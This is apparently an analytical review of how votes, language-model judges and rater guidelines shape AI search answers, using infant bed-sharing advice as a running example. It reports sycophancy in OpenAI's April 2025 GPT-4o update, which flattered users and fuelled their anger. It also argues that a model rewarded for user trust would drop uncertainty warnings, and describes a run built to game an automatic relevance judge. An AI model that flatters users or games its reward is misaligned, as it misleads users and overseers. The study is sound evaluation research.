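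*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) used a randomised experiment to test whether links themselves change people's opinion of an answer. The study recruited 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024, and each read answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, taken from Google's AI answers, but the researchers varied what appeared around it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend.

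Adding reference links raised the average trust rating by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. These effects are small, but since the text stayed the same, the links must have caused them. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also prepared a second version of the answer with one faulty link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the faulty-link group saw three of the seven answers in this version. Trust in those answers was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Even participants who met a faulty link in their first answer, when they were clicking most, didn't trust the answers significantly less.

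Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid. Their conclusion holds for answers with one bad link among good ones, which is probably common, but the experiment didn't test answers in which every link was bad. The evidence on irrelevant links is also weak. The estimated loss of trust was close to zero, but its margin of error was about 0.13 points, so the irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit of having links.

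Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave participants chatbot answers with no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the random citations, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

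Both experiments make the Search Arena finding easier to believe, although neither asked people to vote between two answers. A link gives readers a reason to trust a sentence, and discovering that the link is worthless takes extra work. But the effect may depend on the topic. In Li and Aral's experiment, links significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about vaccines or healthcare. Links might therefore do less to raise a parent's trust in an answer about infant sleep.

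Some participants in the experiment saw answers with coloured highlighting, green where the web supported a statement and orange where the evidence conflicted or was missing. The highlighting reduced trust by 0.16 points, and answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. Part of that loss is appropriate, since people should trust doubtful statements less. But if a developer rewarded a model for gaining users' trust, the model would learn to leave the warnings out.

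Other participants saw a line saying what percentage of users had found the information helpful, a number the researchers had made up at random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the number was between 5 and 35 per cent than when it was between 65 and 95 per cent. Publishing votes may therefore influence later ones, and an answer could stay popular partly because users can see that it is popular.

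### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' votes, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

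OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones that measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written standard, the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

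A new signal can weaken the old one even if nobody intends it to. Suppose that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher reward once thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total. At half, it leads by 0.75 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights. OpenAI also changed the model's use of memory and of fresher data in the same update, and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem.

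Before releasing the update, the company ran offline evaluations that generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a release tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether it gave better answers or flattered them.

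Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users approved of it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Afterwards OpenAI said that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

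Long-term satisfaction, measured for example by a second rating a week later, comes closer to what users value than an immediate vote does. It would work well for answers about a recipe or a laptop, but it works badly for rare harms, however long the delay. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is so rare that almost every parent who received dangerous advice about bed-sharing would still have a healthy baby a year later and might remember the answer as helpful.

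### Whose votes count

People also disagree about what makes an answer good. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses. Each person rated five responses on five qualities (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), for a total of 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response gave different scores in 85 per cent of cases. That figure exaggerates the conflict because it counts a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a disagreement. But some of the differences were systematic. Men rated the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives also rated them higher on this quality than liberals did.

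The researchers then trained seven language models on the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's, by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The way of combining the ratings mattered more. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, about 53 per cent more than the 0.158 reduction from taking a majority vote for each response. Training only on responses where all the raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, even though averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response. This suggests that majority voting did worse because it discards useful information about how strongly people felt and how far they disagreed, not simply because it leaves less data to learn from.

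In another comparison, a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than an agree-or-disagree format, the study's closest equivalent to thumbs-up or thumbs-down voting. The binary format also excluded neutral ratings, so it had less data. A single vote can also hide mixed feelings. People rated 21 per cent of the responses they found emotionally aware as toxic too.

These results come from prompts about gender, and the researchers chose a model without safety training so that raters would see some offensive responses. People would probably disagree less about the toxicity of ordinary search answers. They might disagree just as much about helpfulness, which participants in their fifties rated 41 per cent lower than the youngest group did.

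Bradley-Terry scores can make such divisions worse. If 60 per cent of parents prefer an answer about bed-sharing that opens with reassurance, and 40 per cent prefer one that opens with the risks, a reward model would score the reassuring answer about 0.4 higher. Training that pushes the language model hard towards high scores would then lead it to give nearly everyone the reassuring answer. This would happen even if the majority's preference were faint and the minority's very strong, because each vote counts equally.

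In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short statements from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers, in which participants described in their own words how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent.

Users who explained what they meant by truth wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present all sides so that they could make up their own minds, and others wanted the consensus of experts or reliable sources. A smaller group pointed to scientific methods such as peer review. Some asked for facts even if unpopular or politically incorrect. On the parent's question, an answer based on expert consensus would give the paediatricians' advice, while one that presented all sides might also draw on parents' forums. A user who wanted expert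 consensus and a user who wanted all sides could both vote against the same answer as untruthful, and a reward model would receive two identical votes.

Participants disagreed on some matters. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI model should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't. Of those who mentioned safety limits on what the model may say, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against. Many requests were conditional, such as that the model should avoid rude language unless the user asks for it. A choice between two answers can't record such conditions, and it doesn't distinguish what voters want for themselves from what they think would be good for everyone.

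The statements averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first and leave out much that people take for granted. Two human coders agreed only moderately on which values a statement expressed. Even so, people in the survey quite often asked for a model that admits when it is unsure, whereas in Li and Aral's experiment, visible signs of uncertainty made people trust an answer less and want to share it less. The two studies had different participants, and trusting an answer less isn't the same as disapproving of it. But someone could sincerely want an honest model and still vote for the more confident of two answers.

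### How far the asker's knowledge goes

The best argument for relying on votes is that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted. Miroyan and colleagues make this point about Search Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts. A parent who asks "can my baby sleep in our bed?" may be planning ahead, may have already fallen asleep with the baby by accident, or may want to settle an argument with a grandmother. An expert can't tell which from the question, but the parent can tell at once which answer deals with the real problem. Most prompts in Search Arena were similarly open-ended, with no single correct answer for an expert to check.

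Voters slightly preferred answers that didn't cite Wikipedia, though a developer might assume that an encyclopedia is a better source than a blog and reward answers for citing it. When the researchers read some of the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. One user who asked about sports news chose an answer based on a more recent news report. That voter applied a sensible standard that a general rule about sources would not have included.

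Users know what they wanted to learn, but not necessarily whether the answer is true. They have no special knowledge of whether a cited page supports a claim, and the Search Arena coefficients suggest that voters seldom found out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 conversations from PRISM. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but truthfulness was the most popular request in the survey these users took part in, so wanting accuracy evidently doesn't enable people to recognise it.

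Some voters can check a model's answers. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. Both knew what they were asking, but a developer would want to learn about facts only from the first participant's votes. Votes like the second participant's could also encourage selective exposure, in which people mainly see information that fits their beliefs.

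The argument is also much weaker when developers use votes for training. In RLHF, paid raters often judge answers to questions they never asked, as the participants in Ali and colleagues' study did, so they have no intent of their own to judge by. Even when the voter did write the question, training uses the vote to shape answers for other people. A parent of a healthy three-month-old may rightly prefer an answer that skips the warning about premature babies, but if that vote teaches the model to omit the warning, a parent who needs it won't see it.

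The asker's intent also doesn't determine what is owed to the baby. The social norm of warning parents exists partly because a tired parent may not want to hear the warning.

Developers can correct for some of this by using the extended Bradley-Terry model to compare answers as if they had the same length and number of citations. When Miroyan and colleagues did so and also adjusted for the types of source, the models' scores moved closer together, which suggests that these features accounted for part of the leading models' advantage. The correction is crude, because a longer answer is sometimes better for being longer, and adjusting the scores doesn't make up for what voters didn't know. A more promising approach is to ask voters only what they can judge, such as whether the answer dealt with their question and was easy to follow, and to have someone else check the facts and sources.

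## Language models as stand-ins for human judges

Search companies have paid people to judge search results for decades, which is expensive. A hired rater reads a query and a web page and labels how relevant the page is to the query. The company uses these labels to compare versions of its search engine and to train the ranking model. If a rater marks the NHS page on bed-sharing as irrelevant, a ranking model trained on that label may rank the page lower, and an AI search answer built on the top results may not use it. Since late 2022, Microsoft's Bing has used a language model, alongside expert human labellers, to judge relevance in most of its offline evaluation.

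### Bing's method

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how the company chose its language model judge. They start from gold labels, which are relevance judgments made by the searcher. Hired raters, by contrast, see only the query and have to guess what the searcher wanted.

Some of those guesses are consistently wrong. People often search for a website's name because they want to go there, and raters who don't realise this give the site no credit for appearing in the results. Buying more labels from the same raters repeats the mistake. The traditional remedy is to write guidelines and train raters to follow them.

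Bing instead used searchers' own labels to select a model and prompt. Employees and contractors labelled results during their normal searches, and members of the public also sent feedback. They described what they needed and tagged results as good, neutral or bad, at or close to the time of the search. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of results, one better and one worse, in about ten languages and from about fifty countries. The researchers then tried different prompts and counted how often the model scored the searcher's preferred result higher with each. Bing used the best-performing combination of model and prompt to label results at scale.

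Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work, and a team investigates when the rate or pattern of disagreement changes. Large changes are rare, and the team has sided with the model as often as with the assessors. The system also regularly relabels a fixed set of queries so that engineers notice quickly if something breaks.

The table compares Bing's labellers. Accuracy is each labeller's agreement with the searchers' own preferences, relative to that of typical crowd workers (people with little training, hired online for small tasks).

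| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | 1/20 |

These figures are relative, and Bing hasn't published the baseline. If typical crowd workers matched the searcher 60 per cent of the time, for example, GPT-4 would match about 77 per cent. The human results also depend on Bing's own contracts and training. Still, the ranking is striking because the employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality.

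### Cohen's kappa

Most other studies report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a model and a person each label 100 pages, and each calls half of them relevant. If both labelled at random, they would agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 80, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, meaning they achieved 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

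Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare, as is usual for harmful content. Suppose two raters each flag five answers in 100 as dangerous, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 92 answers, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports similarly low kappas alongside high raw agreement. Both numbers are needed, and it helps to look at the disputed cases.

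Thomas and colleagues used kappa in a public experiment with data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which research teams run their systems on the same queries and assessors judge the results. In the 2004 data, the assessors had written the search topics themselves, so their labels count as gold, although they had invented the information needs for the test. The researchers gave 3,000 topic-document pairs to GPT-4, using 32 prompts made by switching five optional parts on or off.

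Agreement between the model and the human assessors ranged from κ = 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the prompt. Asking the model to rate the page's topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall label helped most, raising κ by 0.21 on average. Asking it to imitate five raters lowered κ by 0.13, and telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered κ by 0.04.

The researchers then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its design, and κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They couldn't tell from the wording why some versions did better than others. A claim that "GPT-4 agrees with people" is therefore incomplete without the exact prompt.

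A developer who has gold labels can cope with this by testing many prompts. The researchers randomly split the documents in half 1,000 times, each time picking the best rewording on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen rewording beat the original prompt on the second half in 989 of the 1,000 splits. A developer without gold labels wouldn't know whether a prompt was good.

People don't agree perfectly either. Thomas and colleagues calculated a κ of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors from an earlier study of TREC documents. In another study, crowd workers who relabelled documents from the 2004 collection scored between 0.24 and 0.52 against the original labels. With a good prompt, GPT-4 already scored within the human range.

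### Results from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer studies cover more models and a wider range of tasks. Several also measured how well people agreed with one another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to grade answers to factual questions, and *DeepSurvey* (2026) used a model to evaluate AI-written surveys of research literature. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 judged whether images matched captions. *NormasTCU* (2026) compared four people with three models, each given two prompts, on the relevance of documents in Brazilian Portuguese. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an automatic judge based on GPT-4o on five sets of web passages from TREC.

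| Study | Task | κ, model and person | κ, person and person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Factual answers | 0.82–0.88 | not reported |
| *DeepSurvey* | Literature surveys | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* | Images and captions | 0.57–0.61 | 0.64–0.68 |
| *NormasTCU* | Relevance | mostly 0.41–0.60 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Meng and colleagues | Relevance | 0.42–0.50 | not reported |

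Kappas from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, since they depend on how common each label is, but they show a plausible pattern. Models agree with people best where there is a definite answer to check against, and less well on relevance, where people also differ. In the three studies that also measured agreement between people, models agreed with people somewhat more than chance would explain, but slightly less than people agreed with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) is an exception. It found an average κ of 0.80 between people on 1,994 items, and 0.81 between GPT-4.5 and people.

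Some reports that language models judge as well as humans overstate the models' performance because they compare the model with a majority vote of annotators. A majority vote is easier to match than a single annotator because it removes individual mistakes. In the study of images and captions, o3 scored 0.65 against the majority vote of three annotators, but only 0.57 to 0.61 against each annotator separately.

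The models in *NormasTCU* agreed with each other (0.63 to 0.91) more than with people, and their labels were too generous. Polling several models may therefore fail to cancel out errors, because models that share a mistake will outvote the one that doesn't. Changing the prompt had little effect on the labels, with a κ of 0.82 or more between each model's two sets of labels. But two prompts are a small sample, and *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025) found that labels on a graded scale depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

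A model can also give the right label for a bad reason. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested this by asking models to mark the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles where people had already highlighted every passage relevant to a query. In one typical set-up, people had highlighted about 62 per cent of the text that GPT-4.1 mini marked, and the model found about 72 per cent of the text that people had highlighted. The models did worst when only a small part of a long article was relevant. A similar case is a leaflet on infant sleep with a single line about premature babies, which some parents would read for that line.

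Saha and colleagues also had the models label whole articles. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accepted over 90 per cent of the relevant articles but also about 70 per cent of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4.1 mini made the opposite mistake and rejected 28 to 39 per cent of the relevant articles. So newer judges aren't always too lenient, and a developer has to measure whether each model accepts or rejects too many articles.

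Human labels may still be worth paying for when a few queries matter a lot. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes earlier work in which small classifiers, trained on 64 to 256 human judgments per topic, matched assessors' labels more closely than prompted language models did. A company could collect that many judgments for common and dangerous queries such as the parent's, though not for every query.

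### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

Bing's judge is private, but Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version, *UMBRELA*, which prompts GPT-4o to grade passages. Meng and colleagues measured this version. TREC then used it in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind AI search. The dispute that followed concerns the track's retrieval part, where each system returned 100 ranked passages for each of 301 queries.

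Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, ranked the systems once with UMBRELA's labels and once with labels from human assessors, who had fully judged 27 of the queries. Kendall's tau (τ), the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite order, was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about one pair in 18. Having people correct UMBRELA's labels, or having UMBRELA filter the passages before people judged them, didn't bring the ranking noticeably closer to the fully human one. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness", where a "run" is one system's set of results.

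A judge with a κ no higher than 0.5 can still rank systems well because each system's score averages over many passages and queries. In Meng and colleagues' data, UMBRELA's κ was at most 0.50, yet τ for one standard measure was between 0.85 and 0.95. If the judge is too generous to every system, the scores rise together and the order stays the same, and random errors mostly cancel out. Averaging helps less with a single query, and *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that UMBRELA's rankings matched the human ones less well on individual topics. A good τ therefore supports using the judge to choose between search engines, but it gives much less assurance about the results for one parent's question.

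Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected to the conclusion, partly on statistical grounds. Weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones, so including them inflates τ. Among the 20 best systems, which researchers need to compare to show progress, τ fell to 0.51, meaning about a quarter of the pairs swapped places. Clarke and Dietz accept that some swaps may be noise, since there were only 27 queries. A second group of human assessors would probably also have disagreed about systems that scored close together, and without one it is hard to say how much of the drop the LLM judge caused.

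### The circularity objection

Their deeper objection would hold even if τ had been perfect. It starts from the claim that judging relevance and ranking results are the same task, since both predict how relevant a passage is to a query. Ian Soboroff of NIST had made this point, although he co-authored the UMBRELA study. Meng and colleagues tested it by turning eight ranking models into judges. These matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the comparisons, which is good evidence that judging requires no special skill beyond those needed for ranking.

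If judging and ranking are the same task, anyone can use a judge as a ranker by having it grade the passages and sorting them by grade. Developers have a legitimate reason to do this, because when Clarke and Dietz re-sorted the track's submissions by UMBRELA's labels, the systems also improved according to the human assessors. A rule against the practice would deny users better results.

A system that ranks passages by a language-model judge's grades will score well with that judge even where the judge is wrong. Clarke's team demonstrated this with a run called uwc1, which they designed to exploit automatic judging. They pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. The run placed 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th out of about 75 under the human assessors' labels. That is still in the top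 half, but the run gained far more under UMBRELA's labels than under the assessors'. The team used a different published prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping a judge's prompt secret would give little protection.

Clarke and Dietz infer from this that a judge's accuracy before developers adopt it is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their simulation, which re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's labels, τ among the top 60 systems fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the judge put more pairs of systems in the wrong order than in the right one. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. The simulation is an extreme case because it used the same labels for ranking and scoring. Real systems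 would copy the judge less exactly, so the damage would probably be smaller.

The last premise is that only people can set the standard, because relevance means usefulness to a person with a task. A model judge, like a simulated user, can only guess what the searcher needed. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had already found a τ of 0.86 with the older GPT-3.5, but they still advised against replacing human assessors because "LLMs are not people".

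This premise is weaker than the others if "people" includes any hired assessor. At Bing, GPT-4's labels were closer to searchers' own judgments than hired raters' labels were. A label is authoritative when it comes from the person who needs the information, and most paid assessors, like the model, are guessing what that person needs. This is a reason to collect more gold labels from searchers, but it doesn't justify giving up on human judgments.

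Other experiments support the claim that language-model judges favour rankings made by language models. Meng and colleagues found that each converted ranker scored its own ranking highest, followed by those of closely related rankers. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared language-model rankers with an artificial "perfect" ranking, made by sorting 100 passages by the human assessors' labels. On one dataset, the perfect ranking had an NDCG of 0.89 under the human labels, compared with 0.75 for the best language-model ranker. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the perfect ranking scored 0.86 and the language-model ranker 0.95.

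Some of this reversal may not be bias. The perfect ranking is perfect only by one set of labels, and a second human assessor would also have scored it lower. Still, Gemini scored even the weakest language-model ranker above it, at 0.88, although the human labels gave that ranker only 0.67. When a model rewrote 2,000 passages from each of two collections, Balog and colleagues found that Gemini didn't rate the new versions as more relevant. The problem seems to be that language-model rankers and judges favour the same passages, rather than that the judges favour AI-written text.

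Website owners can also game a judge. Balog and colleagues cite experiments in which models accepted irrelevant passages after someone had inserted words from the query at random positions. Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between matching words and Llama's ordinary mistakes, so this error may be uncommon unless someone deliberately provokes it. Website owners have a reason to do so, because Bing has retrained parts of its ranking model on its judge's labels. Thomas and colleagues say that this retraining produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step. If they measured the improvement with the same judge, the circularity objection applies to that result too.

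### Ways to keep people in the loop

Bing's defence is that searchers' own labels anchor the system. Thomas and colleagues write that over-fitting to the model "is not yet a problem", because the model's labels match searchers' labels more closely than the raters' labels do. They concede that this may change as language models take on more of the ranking or as websites start tailoring their pages to the model. The defence is a good one as long as Bing keeps collecting fresh gold labels, including for results the model would have rejected, but most academic groups have no supply of such labels.

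Another option is to use a judge unrelated to the system it grades. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating long reports, combined a judge from a different model family with explicit checks against source documents, and withstood a test designed to expose circularity. Using a different family may not be enough by itself, because Meng and colleagues found biases that extended across families, and the high agreement between models in *NormasTCU* suggests that models from different companies often make similar judgments.

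*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024), by Takehi, Sakai and two NIST researchers, including Soboroff, presents LARA, a method for dividing labelling between people and a language model. LARA finds the case where the model's two most probable labels are closest to tied, and a person labels it. The algorithm uses the answer to correct the model's probabilities, which may be systematically too high or too low, and then picks the next case. When the budget for human labels runs out, the corrected model labels the rest.

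They tried this on TREC-8, a collection with about 87,000 topic-document pairs. With a basic prompt, the Llama 3.1 70B model alone ranked the 131 systems with τ = 0.79, and its largest error was 99 places. When people labelled one pair in 64, or about 1,360 pairs, τ rose to 0.88 and the largest error fell to 50 places. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs barely changed τ (0.79). Switching to a prompt based on Thomas and colleagues' raised τ to 0.87 without any human labels, and LARA then added 0.03.

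This makes better use of human effort, but it doesn't test the circularity objection, because TREC-8 took place in 1999, when no system could have copied a language model's judgments. Sending people only the cases where the model is uncertain is also risky. A system that has learned to exploit the model would do so where the model is confident but wrong, and LARA would rarely send those cases to a person. Bing's weekly sample is better suited to catching them because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

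Balog and colleagues also think that model judges should save assessors time rather than replace them, and that experiments with real users remain the best test. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that people still judged relevance in the following year's track, and that teams could submit automatic labels as a separate task for comparison. However, software had generated the queries, which were several sentences long, and GPT-4.1 had helped to split them into the sub-questions that assessors used for scoring. Nobody had ever had the needs that the assessors were judging, so their labels weren't gold labels in Bing's sense.

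### Whether agreement on relevance extends to values and norms

A language model can agree closely with human judges on relevance (a high κ) and still fail to identify which advice is safe for parents, because a blog post that calls bed-sharing harmless can be as relevant as the NHS page.

Thomas and colleagues write that their prompts "do not replace any safety systems", and that Bing handles misinformation separately and uses editorial input for topics such as health. They also say that they don't know how far the model's labels reflect harmful stereotypes. In their best prompt, they asked the model about trustworthiness but didn't define the word, and in the TREC experiment they checked only the overall label.

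Gold labels record what searchers wanted, even when they wanted an unreliable result. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that such results can sway searchers. A tired parent might well tag a reassuring blog post as "good" and an NHS page as "neutral", and a judge that predicted searchers perfectly would reproduce that choice for every parent who asked. It would measure preferences very well but miss the same problems that arena votes miss.

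A developer also can't assume that a model that judges one quality well will judge another well. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compared models' scores with people's on several tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether a summary was grounded in its source, but one of the worst at judging whether the summary was complete. Such a judge might catch a false statement in the answer to the parent but miss that the answer doesn't mention sofas.

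Some studies directly test how well language models judge adherence to norms, though few concern search. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. It compared their judgments with human raters' consensus on what a safe reply looks like, rather than with what the user wanted to hear. Agreement with that consensus (κ) was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

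These figures are encouraging, as they are at least as high as the typical ones for relevance. But the average covers a wide range of criteria, from 0.97 for "No Referral" down to 0.34 for "Embellishes". This is probably because a judge can find a referral to professional help by looking for it in the text, whereas recognising embellishment means comparing the reply with what the user said and deciding whether it went too far. The parent's query has criteria of both kinds. A model could probably check very reliably whether an answer mentions alcohol and smoking. It would be harder to judge whether the answer makes bed-sharing sound safer than it is, though this may have more effect on what the parent does.

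Measuring agreement on a norm also requires deciding whose labels to use. The searcher is the obvious authority on relevance. For advice on infant sleep, a developer could ask paediatricians from the American Academy of Pediatrics or midwives from the NHS. The paediatricians might fail an answer that includes tips on safer bed-sharing, while the midwives might fail one that omits them. No judge could have a high κ with both groups, and a high κ with either would show only that the judge had learned that group's norm.

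## Turning written standards into a training reward

A company can settle whose norm counts by writing a standard and having every judge apply it. Google has given its human raters written instructions since at least 2008, when a copy leaked. The current edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long. In some newer systems, a model scores each answer against written criteria, and the system is trained to raise that score. Anyone can inspect the criteria if the company publishes them, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts when they conflict.

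### Google's instructions to its raters

*Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 16,000 people rate results for Google through outside contractors. They rate Page Quality, which is how well a page achieves its purpose and how much people can trust it, and Needs Met, which is how well a result serves the person who searched.

Google applies its strictest Page Quality standards to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could seriously harm society or people's health, safety or finances. This includes harm to people other than the reader, so a question about sharing a bed with a baby clearly qualifies. Raters assess harm first, and expertise or personal experience can't make up for it. A blog post that calls bed-sharing harmless could therefore get the lowest grade, even if it is warm and well written.

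Needs Met is closer to what users prefer, but Google limits it too. A medical page can be rated "Highly Meets", the second-highest grade, only if it is accurate and reflects well-established medical consensus, unless the user is clearly looking for an alternative view. Raters must also set aside their own opinions and religious beliefs and "represent the cultural standards" of the region they work for. On bed-sharing, an American rater might favour a page that tells parents never to do it, while a British rater might favour the NHS page, which gives safety tips. This adapts the standard to each country but leaves little room for differences within a country. A British rater would apply British standards even for a family in Leeds whose community has always kept babies in the mother's bed.

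No single rating moves a page up or down. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in 2023 that the company pools ratings for each query and then across a sample of queries to produce a score from 0 to 100 called "information satisfaction". He estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. Engineers also run side-by-side tests in which raters compare current results with those from a proposed change, as described in Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*. Google ran 124,942 of these tests in 2023. Court records cited by Rijo show that ratings also serve as training examples, so the written standard already influences the ranking systems through the raters who apply it.

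The guidelines describe the results that Google wants, and its ranking systems predict those results from signals such as links and matching words. Two statements from Google that can sound contradictory can therefore both be true. Google (2026) told Britain's competition authority that it builds its ranking algorithms to find pages that fit the guidelines' definitions of quality and relevance. Three months later, its employee John Mueller said that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported. A website can satisfy the signals without meeting the standard, and a language model can likewise earn a high reward without meeting the standard behind it.

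The 2025 edition of Google's search quality rater guidelines added examples of AI Overviews. Google called the change minor and did not change its overall guidance, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that the new examples seem to mirror those for older features such as featured snippets, which are passages quoted above the results.

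Raters therefore seem to judge a written answer much as they judge any other box that shows information directly on the results page. If most users wouldn't click through, the Needs Met score depends only on the text in the box. The Page Quality score always depends on the linked page. If an AI Overview on bed-sharing linked to an excellent NHS page but omitted that page's line about premature babies, the Page Quality score wouldn't change. A rater would have to notice the omission when scoring Needs Met.

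Google also checks these answers before showing them and evaluates them continually, according to *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026).

### From a checklist to a number

Developers can turn a written standard into a reward by using a rubric, a checklist that a model judge applies item by item. The reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies.

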